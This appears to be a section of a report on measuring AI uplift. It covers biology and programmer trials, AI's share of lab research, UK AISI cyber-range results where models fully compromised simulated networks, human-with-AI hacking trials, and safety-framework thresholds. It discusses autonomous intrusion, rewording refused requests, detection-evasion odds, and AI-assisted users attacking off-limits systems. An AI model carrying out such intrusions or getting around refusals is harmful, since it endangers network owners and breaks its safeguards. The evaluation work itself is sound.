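
Researchers could separate some of these explanations using records they already have. They could take each question an Active Site participant asked before a failure, have a specialist rewrite it with the missing details, and give both versions to the original model and a 2026 model. If the original model answers only the rewritten question correctly, the participant was the obstacle. If only the 2026 model answers correctly, the original model was the obstacle. If the original answer was already correct, the participant probably failed at the hands-on work.

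A new experiment could test practical skill directly. *From Protocol to Pipette* proposes that novices use AI to design a harmless experiment and that trained staff or laboratory robots then carry it out. Researchers could add a group whose designs come from the internet alone, and have novices carry out half the designs from each group. If AI-assisted designs succeed much more often than the others when trained staff or robots carry them out, but not when novices do, practical skill is the bottleneck. If they fail even with trained staff or robots, the high marks on paper were misleading. This experiment would also be closer to a real threat than either kind of trial alone, since an attacker might pay a commercial laboratory to do the work.

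## Studies of time saved

The biology trials mostly measured whether people succeeded. An AI can also help people who would have succeeded anyway to finish sooner or with less effort. Most of the controlled evidence for these gains comes from programmers doing legitimate work.

Time saved can mean a reduction in elapsed time, which is how long someone waits for a result, or in working hours, which is how much human labour goes into it. Suppose a programmer could fix a fault in four hours. She gives it to an AI agent, which works on it for ten hours overnight, and she spends 15 minutes checking the fix in the morning. The AI has saved her three hours and 45 minutes of work, but the fix arrives more than six hours later than if she had done it herself. If she has five agents try different fixes at once, she may get a working one sooner but spend more time reviewing their work.

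### Coin flips, logs and questionnaires

The most reliable way to measure time saved is to take a list of tasks, flip a coin for each to decide whether people may use AI on it, and compare the average times. This takes months and requires people who are willing to work without AI.

Researchers can also start from records of work done with AI and estimate how long people would have needed without it. Epoch AI did this for about 7,500 code changes. It gave three AI models a description of each change, the number of lines altered and a sample of the code, and used the median of their time estimates. This method needs few resources and covers real work, but the time needed without AI is a guess, as it is when investigators estimate the labour behind an attack.

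The easiest method is to ask people how much time AI saves them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, because the two can differ a lot. A programmer might use AI to make in one hour a chart that would otherwise have taken her ten. She was ten times as fast, but if she would never have spent ten hours on it, she gained only what the chart is worth to her.

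### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided for each one whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

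The trial measured the percentage change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts were less accurate, with those in economics predicting a cut of 39 percent and those in machine learning 38 percent.

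By the speed-up formula, the developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were actually slower, at 0.84 times their speed without it. Their estimate was about 1.5 times the actual figure.

These developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they weren't generally bad at judging time. But each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and idling. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for less time.

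Counting output would also have been misleading, because developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code with AI, relative to the expected length of the task. Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before the coin flip, so extra code didn't count as extra work done.

The 19 percent slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code extremely well. Developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite an earlier experiment in which AI cut the time to build a simple web server by 56 percent. The trial may also have missed some of the work where AI helped most. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back important or daunting tasks because he might have been randomly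 assigned to do them without AI.

The self-estimates were wrong because people had no comparison with the same work done without AI. Newer tools may remove the slowdown, but they don't provide that comparison, so the error is likely to persist. An attacker who tells a chatbot that it has saved weeks of work also lacks the comparison, as does an investigator who estimates how long the attack would have taken by hand.

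### Why the trial became harder to run

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with a confidence interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

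METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

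Withholding even one such task can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no speed-up.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much this could matter. Its estimate of the overall speed-up rises from about 6 percent to about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favour AI. The real effect could be larger still, because the data contain little about the people and tasks that AI helps most.

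Developers also found it hard to record their time. Many worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, so they could no longer easily say how long either job had taken. When several agents run at once, elapsed time no longer matches working hours, so a single timer can't measure both.

METR is considering several new study designs, including one in which researchers choose the tasks. Researchers generally choose the tasks in misuse trials already, because participants don't come with planned attacks of their own. This prevents participants from holding back the tasks where AI would help most, although people who dislike working without AI may still decline to join.

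### From programmers to attackers

An intruder's work differs from that of the developers Becker and colleagues studied in ways that probably make AI more useful. The intruder works in an unfamiliar network, and an attack script has to work only once, with no colleague reviewing its style. Checking is often quick too, because a stolen password either opens an account or doesn't. In ordinary software work, checking can take up much of the time AI saves. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites records from 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time and bugs grew several times faster than those gains.

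Other differences make AI less useful to attackers than to legitimate programmers. Attackers may have to get around refusals or replace banned accounts, and a failed attempt can alert someone. A programmer can also usually finish the job without AI, so researchers can compare the times with and without it. If a novice attacker could never finish without AI, researchers can't calculate the time saved and have to compare success rates instead.

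### AI's share of research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers publish many figures about how much of their own research AI does. Their records are far more complete than any investigator's records of an attack, yet the figures don't show how much AI speeds up that research.

| Figure (2026) | What it counts | Out of | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90%, Anthropic, September | Code contributions that Claude wrote | The company's code contributions | Anthropic |
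| 26%, Anthropic, August | Work that Claude led under human supervision | The company's AI research and development | Anthropic's own models |
| 46%, OpenAI, October | Tasks that agents finished without human help | Delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours | OpenAI, apparently with an AI classifier |

The first figure comes from a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Engineers who write only a tenth of the code may be far less than ten times as fast, because writing code is only part of their work. If it used to take 30 percent of their week, and Claude now does nine tenths of it instantly, the speed-up is 1/0.73, or about 1.4. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. For this reason Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that even a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

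The second figure, 26 percent, comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures that all developers could publish. It is closer to a share of the research itself, and it rose from under 1 percent in February. But it leaves out how much Claude speeds up work that people lead. It may also include experiments that people would have skipped, which would raise the percentage without replacing any human labour.

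OpenAI's 46 percent success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If they have 100 tasks of this length and delegate 50, agents that finish 23 have a success rate of 46 percent but complete 23 percent of the total. If the researchers then delegate 80, including harder ones, and the agents finish 32, the rate falls to 40 percent even though the agents do more of the work. The rate was 23 percent in March, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegated. The rate also varies by type of work, from 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models to 79 percent for watching training runs for problems.

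OpenAI had changed its method since its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). In that report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If success is harder to confirm on difficult tasks, excluding the uncertain cases makes the agents look better. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

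Hours of agent time are also hard to interpret because, like Claude's hours in the spying campaign, they measure how long the software ran, not how much human labour it replaced. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. They also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

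Research also has to wait for computing power, for long experiments to finish and for people to decide what to try next. For reasons like these, OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use. Planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote.

### Eight times the code, less than twice the speed

Measures of AI's effect can differ widely within one company, as Anthropic's did in mid-2026. According to The State of AI, a website about the industry, Anthropic's engineers typically merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, which the company called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns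 as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

All three could be true, since staff can produce four times as much without the whole company's research moving four times as fast. How much faster it would move is in dispute. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up the labour about fivefold would be enough.

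Under the speed-up formula, this large disagreement comes from a fairly small difference in f, the fraction of research time that the AI can speed up. A fortyfold gain doubles the pace of research if f is 51 percent, and a fivefold gain doubles it if f is 63 percent. A true fourfold gain would make research 1.6 times as fast in the first case and 1.9 times as fast in the second. The formula is only a rough model, but the calculation suggests that the accuracy of the fourfold estimate matters more than the disagreement. That estimate is a self-estimate, and METR has criticised Anthropic's reliance on surveys of this kind because people's answers are rarely well calibrated.

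Asking people what they would trade may produce more careful answers. EconoTimes reported that the median OpenAI researcher, asked a hypothetical question, would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep its coding agents. If that is the most they would give up, they think 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is still an opinion, but it is much lower than four.

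Outsiders can't determine from public evidence how much AI has sped up Anthropic's R&D. Anthropic shared a large amount of internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

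### When time matters in an attack

Elapsed time matters most when attackers are racing defenders. Suppose an intruder needs T hours inside a network, defenders take D hours on average to detect an intruder, and detection is equally likely in every hour. Then

$$\text{chance of finishing undetected} = e^{-T/D}$$

If D is 20 hours, an intruder who needs 40 hours has a 14 percent chance of success. If AI cuts the time needed to 23.8 hours, as in the ten-step operation, the chance rises to 30 percent, so a 1.7-fold speed-up more than doubles it. If D is 400 hours, the same speed-up raises the chance only from 90 to 94 percent.

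Working faster can also lower an intruder's chance of success, because fast automated tools tend to be noisy. If the noise halves D from 20 hours to 10, the faster intruder's chance drops to 9 percent, lower than if the intruder had worked slowly without AI. Only the hours when defenders could notice the intruder count, so saving time on preparation before the break-in makes no difference unless the intruder is trying to use a newly published flaw before the victims fix it.

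Working hours matter most when labour limits how many victims an attacker can handle. A romance scam may take six weeks because the victim needs that long to trust the scammer. If AI writes most of the messages and cuts the scammer's work from ten hours per victim to one, the scam still takes six weeks, but the same person can run ten times as many. A trial that recorded only how soon each scam paid out would show no time saved.

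For some attackers, neither kind of time matters much. A spy agency with plenty of staff and undetected access to a network may be willing to wait months. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. That would hardly help someone who had a year to spare and whose main difficulty was a later step.

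## Simulated cyberattacks by AI alone and with people

Investigators can't rerun a real intrusion, and they see only the steps the attacker took, not the ones that were left. Testers avoid both problems by using a cyber range, a practice network that an AI can attack repeatedly.

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, design ranges as chains of weaknesses that an attacker has to work through in order. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, and the attacker starts with some access to the network.

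AISI previously relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

### Scoring an attack on a range

Testers can count how many steps the AI completes or how often it completes them all. They can also record what each run costs and estimate how long a human expert would have needed. The number of completed steps measures how far the AI gets. It isn't a task share, because the AI works alone and always does 100 percent of whatever gets done.

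A cyber range with a known list of steps provides a fixed total against which to measure how much a model completed, and real incidents have no such total. Claude's share of the tasks in GTG-1002's campaign depended on which steps Anthropic listed and how an analyst grouped them. On The Last Ones, every model faces the same 32 steps, so their scores are comparable. The list also includes steps that a model never reached, which can't appear in an attacker's logs.

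Testers can compare different kinds of tasks by how many hours each would take an expert. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. It also estimates models' time horizons, the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon for 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or just under threefold growth per year. Any error in the estimated expert hours carries over into the horizon.

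When a model often fails, the cost of one run understates the cost of a success. If each run costs $100 and three in ten succeed, an attacker pays about $333 per success on average.

### The Last Ones

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completion of The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Chaining steps together was evidently much harder than performing them one at a time, since Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges.

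Most of the gap between the averages for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview got past every obstacle. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed across its ten runs. The other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got.

A harmless model and a dangerous one can complete the same average number of steps. If one model always gets stuck at step 17, and another fails at the first step in half its runs but finishes the rest, both average 16 steps. The first never takes over the network, while the second does so in half its runs. RAND recommends measuring bottleneck tasks for a similar reason, because a small gain there could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

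Mythos Preview also failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its score doesn't measure how well it could attack industrial equipment.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete both ranges, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The site's article *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by then become the second model to complete The Last Ones.

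Full completions are closer than average steps to what an attacker wants, but they can make gradual improvement look sudden. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a small rise in the success rate at each step would be enough to double the number of completions:

$$0.963^{32} \approx 30\% \qquad\qquad 0.984^{32} \approx 60\%$$

With only ten runs of each version, some of the improvement could also be luck. Even a 30 percent success rate is dangerous if nobody notices the failures, because an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

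### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. An infrastructure fault cut short one run by GPT-6 Astra.

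| Range | Model | Full completions | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

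The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) argues that this comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take, because it compares building a test with passing it.

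Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network under these conditions. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. But several of the conditions helped the models. AISI tested them without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login credentials, they effectively started with an attacker's foothold in the network.

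Other conditions probably made the attack harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for what the models can do on this range, since a larger budget or better prompts might improve the results. But the models' success rate could be much lower against a company with an alert security team, so the results are not a floor for that.

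Nobody planted an attack route in Zero Energy. This makes the range more realistic, but partial progress is harder to score without a predetermined list of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the range, which could mean that it got nowhere or that it missed by one step. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

Irregular, another evaluator, found a smaller difference between the models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on full attack scenarios of 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest category of tests on real software and hardware. The increase from no completions to 11 out of 11 on Zero Energy therefore probably exaggerates how much the models improved.

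Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. By contrast, Dragos had found that Claude used only well-known techniques in the Mexican breach early in the year.

### People with and without AI

AISI's range tests involve no human attackers, and few experiments compare people hacking with and without AI. The main controlled evidence in cybersecurity comes from RAND's trial with 157 participants and a study with 40. Biology has Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with 153 novices, Amazon's written trial with 527 participants, and several smaller trials.

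AISI commissioned RAND's trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half the participants could use leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. All participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

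Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND suggests that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without helping as much with later tasks. The average number of steps completed would show uplift even if no additional novice finished an attack.

Among the people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because AI may have allowed some weaker novices to finish. The people who finished with AI may therefore have differed in skill from those who finished without it, even though RAND assigned everyone at random.

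Refusals also held people back. Half of the AI group had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. RAND, unlike Hong and colleagues, therefore measured uplift while safeguards partly limited the AI's help.

The smaller, more recent study looked at penetration testing. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a network. The people with AI found more valid weaknesses and reached more of the network, although someone without AI got the highest individual score. The people with AI also attacked far more systems that the rules put off limits.

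Experts scored each finding from 1 point for minor information to 8 points for complete control of a machine. Eight minor findings could earn as much as one takeover, so a higher total doesn't always mean a more dangerous attacker. More people with AI than without it also got results on internal machines, which an outsider could not reach directly, and this is better evidence of uplift than the total score.

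Yu and colleagues ran the same AI alone on the same network, and it failed to get a foothold on any internal machine. The people using it had stepped in 1,131 times, each about once every eight and a half minutes. They approved actions, corrected mistakes and sometimes sent the AI in a new direction. One unaided run is little evidence, but it suggests that an AI can give people substantial uplift even when it can't complete an attack alone.

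Hacking contests involve more people but provide weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed more challenges than 958 teams without them. But teams registered as one kind or the other, so those with AI may already have been more skilled. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. RAND's trial found the opposite pattern, and neither result is strong enough to establish who gains most.

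*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared contestants at a university event with AI agents working alone on the same challenges. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent. Such studies can show how people use the tools, but one student is not enough to estimate uplift.

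### When the AI can do everything

Better models soon surpassed RAND's results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers did little beyond dealing with frozen processes. In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the target, which made the solution easier than on a fresh system.

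Sperisen and colleagues had no new control group, but their result still bears on uplift. Let *a* be the AI's chance of success when it works alone. A person with no skill can give it the goal and wait, so that person's chance of success with AI, p₁, should be at least *a*. If p₀ is the chance without AI, then

$$\text{uplift (difference)} = p_1 - p_0 \ge a - p_0$$

On RAND's harder challenges, p₀ was close to zero and *a* was close to 1, so the uplift for a novice with Claude Code was close to 100 percentage points. The original trial, which used 2025 chatbots, found almost no uplift on the same challenges. Zero Energy doesn't require a control group, because an untrained person would almost certainly fail to break into a hardened network unaided.

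The argument works better for hacking than for laboratory biology, because software can carry out every step of an intrusion on a cyber range, while a person or machine has to handle the cells in a biology experiment. But it depends on the novice not overruling the AI when it is right, and some novices probably did overrule it in Zhang and colleagues' biology trial.

The formula gives only a minimum. If the AI fails alone, *a* is zero, but people may still gain a lot from using it, as Yu and colleagues found. For experts who would succeed without the AI, the minimum is also zero or less, even though the AI could let them attack many more targets. At the median cost per run, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000.

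### From the range to a real victim

The AI's speed would matter more if a security team were trying to detect the attack. Suppose detection takes 20 hours on average. By the earlier formula for intruders racing defenders, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, has a 46 percent chance of finishing undetected. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, the chance is 12 percent. The real chances could be lower if the models were easy to detect, since they had no security team to hide from, or higher if a model worked more quietly once it knew someone was watching.

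Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders. These tests cost more, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Defenders can also use AI, so a test that gives AI only to the attacker may overstate how much AI changes the outcome.

Another obstacle for attackers is getting the model to help. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, so Astra complied about a fifth as often. An attacker can keep rewording refused requests, but an intrusion takes many requests, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the account.

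These safeguards don't help when an attacker can download a comparable model and run it privately. AISI found in mid-2026 that downloadable models were about four months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, according to The Decoder, though it was unclear whether they would match April's large gains. If the gap has stayed the same, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could appear around January 2027.

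The attacker also has to do things that a range leaves out, such as choosing a victim and turning stolen data into money without getting caught. On Zero Energy, the setup error spared the models much of the work of getting in. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold. Suppose a novice has a one in ten chance of getting a foothold and an even chance of getting the model to cooperate. Even if the model never fails after that, the attack has only a 5 percent chance of success. That is far less than 12 out of 12, but it may still be a large increase for someone who had almost no chance before.

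*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency finds that the tools make attackers faster and more persistent, but give them no abilities that a typical attacker couldn't already get. This finding is about people who already attack networks, so the tools could still make a large difference to people who previously couldn't.

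## What the safety frameworks ask for

The wording of the threshold in a developer's safety framework determines whether twelve successful attacks out of twelve on a practice network oblige the developer to do anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in early December, has thresholds for biology and AI research but none for hacking. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* have thresholds for all three. OpenAI was rewriting the April 2025 version of its framework in August 2026.

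| Risk | Developer | What the model has to do | Measure | Who gets the help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, known weapons | Anthropic | "significantly help" make and use them | Uplift | People with basic technical training | None stated |
| Biology, novel weapons | Anthropic | "functionally substitute" for rare experts | Uplift | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 |
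| Biology | OpenAI (High) | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Uplift | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 |
| Biology | Google | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Biology | Meta | "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario | Uplift | Small groups with low or moderate skill | No general-purpose AI |
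| Hacking | OpenAI (High) | Remove bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating them | Uplift or full automation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hacking | OpenAI (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws "without human intervention" | Full automation | Nobody | None |
| Hacking | Google | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Uplift | Any attacker | No generative AI |
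| Hacking | Meta | Make major attacks possible for "significantly less cost and/or time" | Time and cost saved, automation | Any attacker | No frontier AI |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all its researchers and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Full automation or time saved | Its own staff | Expected and past rates of progress |
| AI research | OpenAI (High) | Match a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher | Added labour | Its own researchers | 2024 |
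| AI research | OpenAI (Critical) | Produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time | Time saved | Its own staff | 2024 |
| AI research | Google | Substantially speed up AI progress, or "fully automate" any research team | Time saved or full automation | Its own staff | Historical rates of progress |
| AI research | Meta | Speed up development until safety testing can't keep pace | Time saved | Its own staff | Speed of its safety testing |

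No threshold in the table uses a partial AI share, such as 80 percent of the tasks. Several require full automation, which is an AI share of 100 percent. At 100 percent, the choice of unit matters little, because an AI that does every step also issues every command and works every hour. The only exception is a count of decisions, which can give a lower share because a person may have chosen the goal.

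### Help for novices and for specialists

The biology thresholds are mostly about people with little training. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, May 2025) found a version of this "non-expert uplift" threshold in the frameworks of all six Forum members, which then included Amazon and Microsoft as well as the four developers in the table. It also notes that every member qualifies the uplift with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each developer has to decide for itself how much uplift meets that description.

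Small differences in how a threshold is worded can change whether a model meets it. Amazon's threshold, as the Forum quotes it, is help that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1 to 10 percent would have an uplift ratio of 10, which most people would call significant, but it wouldn't meet Amazon's threshold because the novice would still fail nine times out of ten.

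Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires a different comparison. It assumes a team that already has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The threshold depends on whether the model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. A direct test would compare a team that has the model but no specialist with a team that has a specialist but no model. Anthropic's exercises on protecting rice came fairly close to this, except that the teams with a specialist also had the model.

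### Hacking thresholds

The hacking thresholds cover both uplift to people and automation, probably because software can carry out a whole intrusion. The main biology thresholds concern uplift to people, but OpenAI's Critical level for biology also covers a model connected to laboratory equipment that makes a dangerous agent with no human involved.

Google's hacking threshold is the broadest because it covers expected harm from any attacker, so a model that only made attacks cheaper could still reach it. The threshold requires "sufficient" uplift, but Google gives no figure for this.

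Meta is much more specific about testing. It starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges and checks whether the model can solve each one at least once in ten tries. If the model does so on 75 percent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't release it in that form until harder tests are finished. Because the model gets ten tries, it can receive this rating even if it fails most of them. If it solves a challenge with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 75 percent when p is only about 13 percent.

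The harder tests include breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish "without triggering any alerts". A completed run on AISI's Zero Energy range might not meet that standard, because the range had no security team to respond to any alerts the attack could have set off. Meta also tests whether a model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back. This test should identify an AI like the one in the ten-step operation, which had a small task share because it did only the step the novice found hard.

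Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for hacking, although attackers used its model in some of the best-documented cases. Even if Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in GTG-1002's spying campaign, that figure could not have triggered stronger safeguards under the current framework. Anthropic handles hacking through other rules, including its usage policy, and can still ban accounts and add filters.

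### Faster AI research

The thresholds for AI research are based on the developer's own rate of progress. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is that a generational improvement in models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the speed-up formula, an AI could make research five times faster only if it took over work that accounts for at least 80 percent of research time, even if it did that work instantly. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which would require the AI to take over at least half.

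Anthropic's doubling refers to the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, one year brings two years' progress, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Doubling only the expected rate is therefore not enough. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, and that AI brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one, but the threshold would not be met because the pace would be no faster than in the past. Anthropic changed the policy in July 2026 to make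 this explicit. It wants to detect when AI progress starts to become self-reinforcing, and an AI that merely offsets a slowdown doesn't show that this has begun. The drawback is that the threshold can miss a very large contribution from AI.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"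 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models were already past what METR calls the "early warning threshold", though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

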